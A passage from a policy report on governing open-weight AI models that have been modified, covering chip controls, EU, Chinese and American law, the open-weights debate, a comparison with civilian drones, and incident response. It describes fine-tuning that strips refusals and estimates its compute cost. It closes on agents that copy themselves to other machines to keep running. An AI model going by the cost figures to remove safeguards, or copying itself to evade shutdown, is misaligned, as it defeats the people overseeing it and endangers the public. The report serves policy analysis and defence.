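| The fine-tuning job above | 2.9 × 10^19 | 340,000 | 100 seconds |
| Anthropic's removal of most of GLM-5.3's refusals | 3 × 10^21 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| A million dollars of computing | 7 × 10^23 | 14 | 4 weeks |
| Training at the threshold | 10^25 | 1 | 13 months |

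The American limit makes some sense as a way to slow the training of large new models, because a company restricted to 750 chips would need over a year to reach 10^25 operations. But 750 chips are enough for almost any modification of an existing model. Even an attacker who spent a million dollars, about what OpenAI assumed in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, would stay well below the EU's threshold.

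Lowering the threshold to catch these jobs would also catch nearly every company that adapts a model to its own work. The operations are the same whether someone trains a model to answer customers or to stop refusing harmful requests, so a regulator cannot infer the purpose from the number of operations. Legal duties for people who modify models have their own thresholds, which have the same problem.

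The American measures are also poorly targeted for preventing harmful modification. They screen customers for ties to China or another restricted country, so they are unlikely to stop a French or American fraudster who rents one server. A cloud provider that verifies every customer's identity could at least help the police trace the fraudster afterwards.

### Where hardware still limits misuse

Running a large model takes a lot of memory, because the weights have to be available whenever the model produces a token. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, needs about 525 gigabytes for its weights alone. Holding them takes at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means a server with eight. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a laptop.

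Fine-tuning can take much more memory than running a model, because the software also stores working numbers for each weight it changes. Changing every weight in a common setup takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 16.8 terabytes for the larger model. This would fill the memory of 210 chips, which is beyond most individuals but far below the American limit of 750. Methods that change only a small part of the model need much less memory.

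The hardware limit is tighter for someone who wants to run many agents at once. If one eight-chip server can run 100 agents, a fleet of 700, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face attack, would need seven servers, or 56 chips. A fleet of 10,000 would need 800 chips and cost about $38,000 a day at the same $2 per chip per hour. Agents that spend most of their time waiting for web pages would need fewer chips, and agents that read long documents would need more.

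Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on the number of chips available to run AI systems as well as on the systems' abilities. Crimes that rely on volume, such as mass fraud, also depend on both. A provider renting out 800 chips has good reason to ask what they are for, and it could cut off access to them in an emergency. But an attacker who needs only one capable agent to break into a company can manage with a single server.

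Compression weakens this barrier. At 16 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model would need 2,100 gigabytes and four eight-chip servers. Compressing the weights to 4 bits lets it fit on one server, usually with only a small loss of quality.

Checking customers becomes still less effective as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. If that continues, an ability that needs a rented server today will run on a gaming computer within about a year, and no cloud provider will be able to check who is using it. An 8-billion-parameter model also needs about a sixth as many operations per token as one with 49 billion active parameters, so the same chips could run a larger fleet. Hardware therefore limits the newest abilities most, much as hosting does while open models catch up.

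### Privacy, cost and evasion

A cloud provider might have to examine a customer's training data to tell whether a fine-tuning job is harmful. A hospital that adapts a model to patient records could hardly agree to this. The measures now in use are less intrusive. The American rule concerns who owns the customer, and Nvidia's software collects data about the equipment. This avoids much of the privacy objection, but it also means the checks can't detect a harmful modification.

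Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) note in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that the Chip Security Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting duties. Suppliers that use the exemption for American companies in the five countries already have to report every month who bought which chips, and how many. Nvidia provides its tracking software free, but a small cloud company still needs staff to investigate who owns its customers. These costs seem reasonable for sales of hundreds of chips. Catching people who modify AI systems for harm would require the same checks for every rental of a single server, where the costs would be much harder to justify.

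Smugglers won't fill in the forms, so catching them takes other checks. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that restricted Nvidia B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Location checks and inspections should make large diversions easier to notice, partly because a chip that stops reporting is suspicious, but they can't catch everything. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If 0.1% of them disappeared, the 100 missing chips would be far too few to train a leading model, but they would fill twelve servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model.

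Companies can also evade the controls without smuggling chips, by renting them abroad. Before the new rule, Nvidia had reportedly told customers that it would not sell to those renting more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Under that policy, a data centre with 10,000 chips could have rented out 5,000 of them, more than six times the government's new limit. That limit appears to apply separately to each data centre or linked group, so a company could rent from several unconnected ones, although training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

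Chip controls may affect misuse more by limiting which open-weight models exist than by stopping people from modifying them. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from Chinese companies, which the American controls are meant to hold back. Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 almost four years after the controls began. It might have released such a model sooner without them, but nobody can say how much sooner.

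## Assigning legal duties for modified systems

Legal duties can apply to anyone who publishes, modifies, hosts or uses a model, including someone with one rented server, whereas chip controls mainly affect people who need a lot of hardware. But the AI laws of 2026 place most duties on the original developer. Whether they cover someone who modifies a model depends largely on how much computing power the modification takes, so a person who removes a model's safeguards usually falls outside them.

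A regulatory duty, such as testing a model before release, applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a regulator enforces it. Liability is the obligation to compensate someone who has been hurt, and the victim normally has to bring the case and prove it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model and supplies it in the EU under their own name, whether paid or free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations,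 the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

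Removing safeguards takes far less computing than this.

| Modification | Computing used | Threshold | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's removal of most of GLM-5.3's refusals | 3 × 10^21 operations | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | 1,100 times |
| The same effort spent on gpt-oss-120b | 2,200 chip-hours | 700,000 chip-hours | 320 times |
| A million dollars spent on gpt-oss-120b | 500,000 chip-hours | 700,000 chip-hours | 1.4 times |

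The top row assumes that GLM-5.3 has systemic risk and that the modifier doesn't know how much compute Z.ai used. The other rows use chip-hours, priced at $2 each, as a rough substitute for operations. Even an attacker with a million dollars could stay below the threshold.

Some modifications are large enough, such as the heavily retrained Llama 2 derivative that Zhu and colleagues examined, but removing refusals does not require training on that scale.

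The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its threshold. It set the threshold as a fraction of the computing used to train the original model so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. It also reasoned that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of small modifications. If so, a developer who ignores that refusals can be removed with little computing hasn't assessed the model's risks properly, and tests like OpenAI's become part of complying with the law.

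The Commission might also be able to act against the modifier. The computing test is only indicative, and *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the central issue. The jump in compliance that Dombrowski and colleagues measured after removing the Llama models' safeguards is arguably a significant change in risk, however little computing the removal took. The modifier would reply that the Commission's FAQ ties provider status to the one-third computing test. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

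If the Commission won, the Act would in effect prohibit people from publishing the most capable models with their safeguards removed. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce its risks, and someone who removed the safeguards could hardly claim to have done that. The Act might also cover companies that accidentally weaken safeguards during harmless fine-tuning, so the Commission would probably need to consider intent. Some hobbyists would still fall outside the Act, because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they are free.

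### The open-source exemption

A developer who publishes an open-weight model has fewer duties under the Act if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, the developer doesn't make money from access to it, and the weights and basic information about the model are public. The developer doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there, which leaves the Commission with no local contact. The copyright policy and the summary of training data remain compulsory.

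Developers can forbid dangerous uses in the licence and keep the exemption, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. They can also verify who downloads the model. They lose the exemption if they allow only non-commercial use.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, but a capable open model can fall below the compute threshold at which the Act presumes that risk. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, which would put it below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

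The exemption leads to an odd result for modifiers. Suppose someone removes the safeguards from a model that has no systemic risk, uses enough computing power to legally become its provider, and gives away the modified model. They would owe the public a copyright policy and a summary of the harmful examples they trained it on, but no assessment of what the model could now do.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, but a recall would only stop the provider from supplying more copies.

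### China's guidance on released models

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes the problem more directly than the EU does. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists two weaknesses of open-source models: people can remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms, and nobody can apply a fix to every copy. The committee also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules and users can't adjust them.

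TC260 wants to clarify who is responsible for safety, and the parties it names include developers, service providers and users. It doesn't list people who modify published models separately, though they might count as developers.

The committee released the framework on 14 September under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is guidance meant to build agreement on good practice, so ignoring it isn't an offence in itself. It may still influence later rules, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body.

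China has had binding rules for generative AI services since 2023, and they cover both open and closed models. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that these rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, a more relevant policy issued in May 2026 requires developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and officials are drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. A company can follow such rules for agents it runs itself, but if it publishes a model's weights, it can't make people in other countries follow them.

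### What American law says about derivatives

The federal regime for the most capable models is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the underlying executive order let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power a model's training must use for the regime to cover it.

*Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government nevertheless pulled a single model, Anthropic's hosted Fable 5, in June 2026. The order could work because Anthropic controlled the model, but it would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

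California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of "frontier models". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. SB 315 also requires an independent audit. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based, but cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring count only a handful of such models today, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

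Illinois's SB 315, in the text the General Assembly published after the bill's first passage, counts toward a derivative model's total the computing for "the original training run" and for later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording is ambiguous. Someone who removes the safeguards from a model already above 10^26 operations produces another model above that threshold, so on a literal reading a hobbyist could become a frontier developer in an afternoon. The more natural reading is that a developer has to add up only its own training runs. A modifier would then need about $140 million of computing, at the same $2 an hour, to reach the threshold alone.

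A Senate amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly explicitly covered derivatives. When an unaffiliated person modifies a model, it excluded the original developer and included the modifier only if they meet the definition themselves. The definition in the text after first passage omits those sentences. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that several of the Act's more onerous duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a lone modifier would avoid those duties however the definition is read. New York's definitions are similar enough to Illinois's that the same question probably arises there.

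California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of very large models take precautions against harm from derivatives as well as from the originals. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down, except for copies outside their control. Nobody could have lawfully published the weights of such a model without that exception, but it would have made the shutdown duty useless against copies stripped of their safeguards. The public would then have depended on the precautions the developer took before release.

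The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a later bill introduced in February, would move in the other direction. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer who released a model knowing that people would remove its safeguards might then be liable only if a court considered the release reckless.

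### The dispute over restricting open weights

The American debate over open weights became much more heated in July 2026, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, technology companies published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. It gained 77 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined.

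The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models let more people find and repair flaws. Closed models can fail or leak too, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

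Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would not protect against misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

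Amodei also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The signatories have a better case in cybersecurity, because Hugging Face's staff needed an open model to investigate the July break-in, but their general claim doesn't follow from that one field.

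Both sides have money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

The most important disagreement is about when someone has to produce evidence. If regulators wait for demonstrated harm, thousands of people will already have copied the weights, and restricting the developer can do little. Testing before release avoids this only if testers examine what the model can do after modification. The tests would also have to apply worldwide, as Amodei acknowledges, because a model published in one country is available everywhere.

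In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose a middle course of tiered access, with stricter conditions for more capable models. A developer could publish a model openly once credible evidence showed that safeguards and society's defences could deal with the risks. In a later opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes.

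They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting tests like OpenAI's. Common standards would help with this problem, which voluntary frameworks such as Tse and colleagues' can't solve alone. But the proposal leaves open who would set the tiers and what would happen to a developer in a country that didn't adopt them. Özcan and colleagues expect the proposal to develop from voluntary efforts into binding law, which could take longer than the few months by which open models trail closed ones.

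### One stripped model and four parties

Suppose a company in California publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 computing operations. A man in Germany spends $4,400 removing its refusals and uploads the result under a false name. A company in Singapore sells access to the modified model. A customer in Brazil uses it to break into a Polish hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel operations for a week.

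| Party | EU AI Act | American state laws | TC260's framework, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in California | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Developer |
| Modifier in Germany | Probably not a provider | Probably not a frontier developer | Perhaps a developer |
| Host in Singapore | Perhaps the provider of an AI system, if it sells in the EU | Not a frontier developer, as it trained nothing | Service provider |
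| Attacker in Brazil | No provider duties | No developer duties | User |

The stripped model may therefore have no provider of its own under the AI Act. A model hub wouldn't count as the provider either, because the Commission gives that role to the developer who uploads the model. The attacker has still committed a crime, but Polish police have to identify him and get Brazil's help.

The Commission could fine the developer for failing to assess the risk of modification, without having to prove that the failure caused the break-in. This makes regulatory duties much easier to enforce than liability. If the developer did everything the Act requires and the hospital was attacked anyway, the Commission would have no reason to fine it.

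The hospital wants compensation, which the Commission's guidelines don't cover. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and can treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the German hobbyist may not be liable under it. It also compensates only individuals, so a patient might have a claim, but the hospital would have to rely on national negligence law. In the United States, a claim would depend on each state's negligence and product liability law. China's framework is guidance, so a claim there would also have to rest on other law.

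The further a defendant is from the attack, the harder the hospital's case is to prove. Against the attacker, the hospital has to show only that he broke in. To win against the German who modified the model, it would also have to prove who he is, that the attacker used the model sold in Singapore, that this model was the German's version, and that the attack would have failed without it. If the hospital has an even chance of proving each of these four points, independently of the others, its chance of proving them all is 1 in 16, or about 6%.

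Some of these points are easier to prove than others. If investigators get the host's file, comparing its weights with the original model's would show fairly reliably where the file came from. Showing which customer sent the commands depends on logs that the host may not have kept. The last point may be the hardest to prove, because the modifier can argue that the attacker would simply have used another stripped model.

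The developer has the money to pay, but it can argue that one stranger deliberately removed its safeguards and another committed a crime. The hospital would have to show that the developer should have foreseen both acts and was careless to publish. California's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids most of this difficulty because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

The Singapore company looks like the best target for regulation. It has an address and a bank account, takes customer payments, and knows that the model it sells has no safeguards. A law could require such hosts to verify their customers and keep logs, which would also help investigators trace attackers. But a customer could avoid those checks by downloading the same model and running it on a rented server.

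## Civilian drones: identification, locked firmware and conversion to weapons

Legal duties on an original developer do little to restrain whoever modifies the system later. Regulators and manufacturers of civilian drones faced this problem years before AI developers did. In the United States, they tried two remedies on a large scale: a rule requiring drones to identify themselves in flight, and built-in software limits on where they can fly.

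The Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast that Americans would have more than a million commercial drones and about 1.87 million recreational ones by the end of 2025. The commercial figure may include many drones that nobody flies any more. A later FAA forecast, quoted by Unmanned Airspace, gives 1.07 million commercial registrations but only 424,000 active ones.

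### What a drone has to broadcast

The FAA rule *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires most drones to broadcast a radio message called Remote ID. The message gives the drone's serial number or a session number, its position, height and speed, the position and height of the operator's control station, the time, and whether there is an emergency. Rupprecht Law, an American law firm, explains that most personal wireless devices within range can receive the message. Only the FAA and authorised police can match the number with the owner's name, much as with a car's number plate.

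Current U.S. federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require a drone with built-in Remote ID to broadcast from takeoff until it shuts down. If the signal stops, the operator must land as soon as practicable.

GAO's *Drones* (2024) describes three ways to comply with the Remote ID rule: flying a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a separate module, or flying at a site the FAA has approved for drones without it. A module broadcasts the drone's takeoff location instead of the operator's current position, so police who go there may not find the operator. Drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are exempt when flown purely for recreation, because the rule covers only drones that require registration.

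The FAA had also proposed that drones report their position over the internet, but it dropped this requirement after finding more difficulties than it expected. As a result, only a receiver near the drone can pick up its message. The range is about 10 miles at best, and the United States has no single network of receivers.

### How many drones comply

Operators had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA said it might not penalise them until March 2024 because many would find the deadline difficult or impossible to meet. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA, gives the registration figures for April 2025, a year after the grace period ended.

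| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID equipment listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% |
| Both | 871,264 | 346,831 | 40% |

These figures show what owners declared, which may differ from what their drones broadcast. Radio sensors that detect Remote ID can't measure the difference, because they miss every drone that doesn't send it.

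The U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) expected officials to use Remote ID to distinguish compliant operators from those who might pose a risk. That works well only if nearly everyone complies. Suppose 1,000 drones are flying around a city during a major event, and one of them is hostile and isn't broadcasting Remote ID. Police would have about 600 drones to investigate if 60% of the others weren't broadcasting either, but only about 51 if that share were 5%.

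Remote ID can still expose people who break other rules while broadcasting. ASSURE found that about 22% of detected drone activity was above the general 400-foot height limit. One flight began at a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute, Indiana, and passed over a federal prison and then the county jail. The researchers called this flight suspect, although they had no access to records that would show whether the operator had permission.

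### What police could do with the signal

The state, local and tribal police GAO asked about Remote ID for its 2024 review knew little about it and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it. To find out who owned a drone, an officer had to send its number to one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also handled matters such as drug smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. Most flights ASSURE recorded lasted less than 35 minutes, so the drone would usually have landed long before the police learned the owner's name.

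The delay was less of an obstacle for drones with built-in Remote ID, because they broadcast the operator's position. An officer with a suitable receiver could go and speak to the operator without consulting the register. But officers had to know this was possible, and one local force told GAO that it didn't know how to use Remote ID.

By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and in March it showed police at a conference how to use an application for this. GAO still lists its recommendation on a separate Department of Homeland Security app as open, although the department had expected to finish by August 2025. The Justice Department chose not to join the FAA's arrangement and has no direct access to the data. Police got a practical way to look up owners about five years after the rule's publication, and anyone planning identifiers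 for software agents should expect a similar delay.

### Flight limits that the manufacturer removed

The second remedy, geofencing, came from manufacturers. Software checks the drone's satellite-derived position against a map and can block flight in forbidden zones. The choices of the Chinese company DJI matter most here. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected in ASSURE's follow-up study, which used 166 sensors at 64 locations. That share excludes drones that don't broadcast, including many home-built ones.

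DJI (2025) says it introduced geofencing in 2013, when consumer drones were new and few rules covered flying them. It wanted to stop customers from accidentally entering restricted airspace around places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S* instead dates the system to 2015, after a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn. DJI is probably the better source on its own product's history.

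On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. Operators who install the update see an alert when they approach restricted airspace, but the software no longer stops them. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024.

DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. DJI's maps also didn't always match the FAA's. Even after getting instant official permission to fly near an airport, an operator could still have to wait for DJI to review a separate request by hand, which was a particular problem for emergency services.

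These reasons are plausible, and the earlier European change supports DJI's denial that American politics prompted the decision. DJI's claim that geofencing was always educational and never a form of enforcement is less convincing, since operators needed an unlocking licence to fly in a no-fly zone. DJI also says there was no evidence of increased risk after the European change, but it gives no data.

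ASSURE predicted that the American change would lead to more flights near airports, prisons and other protected places, but it had finished collecting data before the change. DroneXL later linked the loss of geofencing to the follow-up study's finding that 58% of flights in areas where FAA maps set height limits around airports exceeded those limits. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* confirms that a significant share did so, but doesn't blame DJI. Some of these operators may have had separate permission, and the figure alone doesn't show whether the share was lower before January 2025.

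Geofencing was probably most effective at stopping careless customers. Someone who meant to attack an airport could have bought another make, built a drone or tried to modify one. The American case also shows a weakness unrelated to tampering, which is that one company controlled the safeguard on nearly all the drones detected and could withdraw it for its own reasons, since no regulator required it. A government that wants to rely on such a lock would have to make it compulsory and give legitimate users a quick way to unlock it.

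### Conversion for war

Remote ID and geofencing were unlikely to restrain an army. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both sides used civilian drones to find targets and converted some to carry explosives. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month. In February 2025 the institute attributed 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones, the kind front-line units use.

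By then, both sides were assembling large numbers of small attack drones from commercially available parts instead of converting finished products. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025. Safeguards in a consumer drone's firmware have no effect on drones that a workshop builds from parts and runs on its own software.

Sales limits did little to keep civilian drones out of the war in Ukraine. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 to keep its products out of combat, but both armies continued to get them through resellers and volunteers. The New York Times reported in March 2023 that, according to Russian customs records, more than $12 million worth of Chinese drones and parts had entered Russia since the invasion. Manufacturers can choose their direct customers but have little control over resale.

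**Export controls** were a stronger measure. From September 2023, China, the main source of the parts, required licences to export certain drones, engines and radio equipment, and banned the export of other civilian drones for military use. In May 2025, Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while still supplying Russia. China denied arming either side. If Zelensky was right, the controls had more effect on which army got the drones than on whether armies used them.

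Investigators can **trace** a drone's components from its wreckage. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, examined Iranian-made drones recovered in Ukraine in 2022 and found components from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. The drones were military but contained ordinary commercial electronics. The findings gave officials and manufacturers specific supply routes to investigate but didn't stop production, and Russia went on to make the same type of drone in large numbers itself.

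### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' intended uses when possible. The pledge was voluntary and didn't bind non-signatories such as Ghost Robotics, which had let another company display a rifle on its four-legged robot in 2021.

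In May 2024, footage from a Chinese military exercise with Cambodia showed a robot dog carrying a rifle. Observers thought it resembled a Unitree model. If it was one, the footage would show how little a manufacturer's promise restrains later owners. It wouldn't prove that Unitree broke its promise, because an army can buy a robot from a reseller and add the weapon itself.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, consider a larger danger: an attacker taking over many robots at once through their software. Their worst scenarios assume AI as capable as a person at any intellectual task, so they are warnings about the future, not evidence of present misuse. The researchers recommend building safety into robots from the start, favouring specialised designs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A specialised robot is harder to misuse because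 new software can't give it stronger arms or a longer range. But customers want robots that can do many jobs, and the researchers found few restrictions that wouldn't threaten competitiveness.

### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's current mandate is to draft elements of a possible agreement, preferably by the end of 2025, and report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so one state can block a text that most others support. The General Assembly needs only a majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution to hold further consultations.

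The talks deal with civilian technology mainly by protecting it. In 2019 the states adopted principles that include a commitment not to hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology or access to them. Under another principle, states that develop or acquire new weapons should consider the risk that terrorists could obtain them. An agreement along these lines would govern what armies do with converted drones but place few direct duties on the companies that make civilian ones.

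### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Owners can modify both a drone and an open-weight model, but the two differ in what happens after the first successful modification.

| | Civilian drone | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying another user | Someone has to make, sell and ship another drone | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| Evidence after an attack | Often wreckage with traceable parts | Sometimes only messages or server logs |
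| Stopping it during an attack | Defenders can jam it or shoot it down | Defenders can block an agent, but the file remains usable |

At the rate of loss estimated in 2023, Ukraine needed about 120,000 replacement drones a year, and suppliers, customs officers and the enemy had a chance to stop each one. By contrast, a criminal who loses access to one rented server can load the same AI model onto another, so the argument that released models can't be contained applies less strongly to drones. Even so, controls on sales and exports failed to keep civilian drones out of the war.

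AI agents are easier to control than drones in one respect. A drone can take off without anyone's permission, so its operator can fly it without broadcasting its identity. But an agent needs a bank's approval to move money, and the bank can refuse if the agent doesn't identify itself.

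## Responding when a harmful version is already in circulation

Nobody can collect every copy of a harmful model, so a response has to limit what people can do with the copies that remain. Writers on AI emergencies mostly start from the routine companies follow after a computer break-in. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the steps in order as detection, verification, response and recovery. It divides the response into stopping the harm and then removing its source.

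Responding to a stripped derivative that people are already downloading involves about six tasks. There is little public data on how quickly hubs and cloud providers act, so the times below are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared.

| Step | Who can act | Likely speed | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm what the system is | Anyone with the file or a way to question the model | Hours to days | Copies known only from the messages they wrote |
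| Work out who is behind it | Police, and companies with logs | Days to months | Copies on private machines whose users leave few traces |
| Remove it from hubs and hosts | Hubs, and companies that sell access | Minutes after a decision, which may take weeks | Every copy someone has already downloaded |
| Cut off accounts and rented chips | Cloud providers, banks, mail and telephone companies | Hours after someone identifies the account | Copies on the attacker's own or hacked machines |
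| Warn and protect likely targets | Government agencies, software makers, banks | Hours for a warning, weeks or months for repairs | None, if the defence works against any attacker |
| Share findings | Everyone above | Days | Copies that nobody has examined |

Investigators can learn the most from the model file itself, so a model hub should keep a copy before it deletes the upload. If investigators have only a batch of scam letters, they should start protecting the recipients without waiting to find out which model wrote them.

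Attribution can mean finding the person who modified the model, the person who published it or the person who used it in an attack. Finding the attacker is usually most urgent, because they may be about to attack someone else. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, so tracing a stranger's agent could easily take months. The remaining steps shouldn't have to wait for attribution.

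Hubs should remove a harmful derivative quickly because removal can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. If a derivative gets 500 downloads a day, removing it on day 3 leaves about 1,500 copies in circulation, while removing it on day 30 leaves about 15,000. Early removal also keeps the derivative from many people who wouldn't know how to make their own version. The hub should also send the file's hash to other hubs, or the same file may stay available on another site, as happened with one of the malicious models on Hugging Face.

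Closing the email and bank accounts used in a fraud is more effective than suspending a server, which an attacker can quickly replace. Even a fraudster with a private copy of the model needs email accounts to write to victims and a bank account to receive their money.

A public warning should describe the attack without naming the model. Finance staff benefit from knowing that someone is sending convincing requests in a colleague's voice. Naming the model behind the requests wouldn't help them, and other fraudsters might download it. Sharing findings carries the same risk, so model hubs, developers and police need a private channel for the technical details.

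Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that improvising the whole response to an AI crisis would probably be too slow. It recommends having tools ready for particular situations and channels already in place between technical experts and policymakers. China has made some preparations of this kind. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), it classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and its standards committee TC260 issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide's title suggests it is for services, so it probably helps less with copies of a model that no company runs.

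### An agent that keeps itself running

If police arrest someone who is using a model with its safeguards removed, that person's attacks stop. Other people still have the model, but each of them has to decide to commit a crime. However, an agent that can copy itself to new machines may keep running after police arrest the person who started it.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision. An agent that only opens more sessions with a hosted model doesn't meet this definition, and the model's provider can end all the sessions at once. The most worrying case is therefore an agent that runs on open weights and breaks into the computers it needs.

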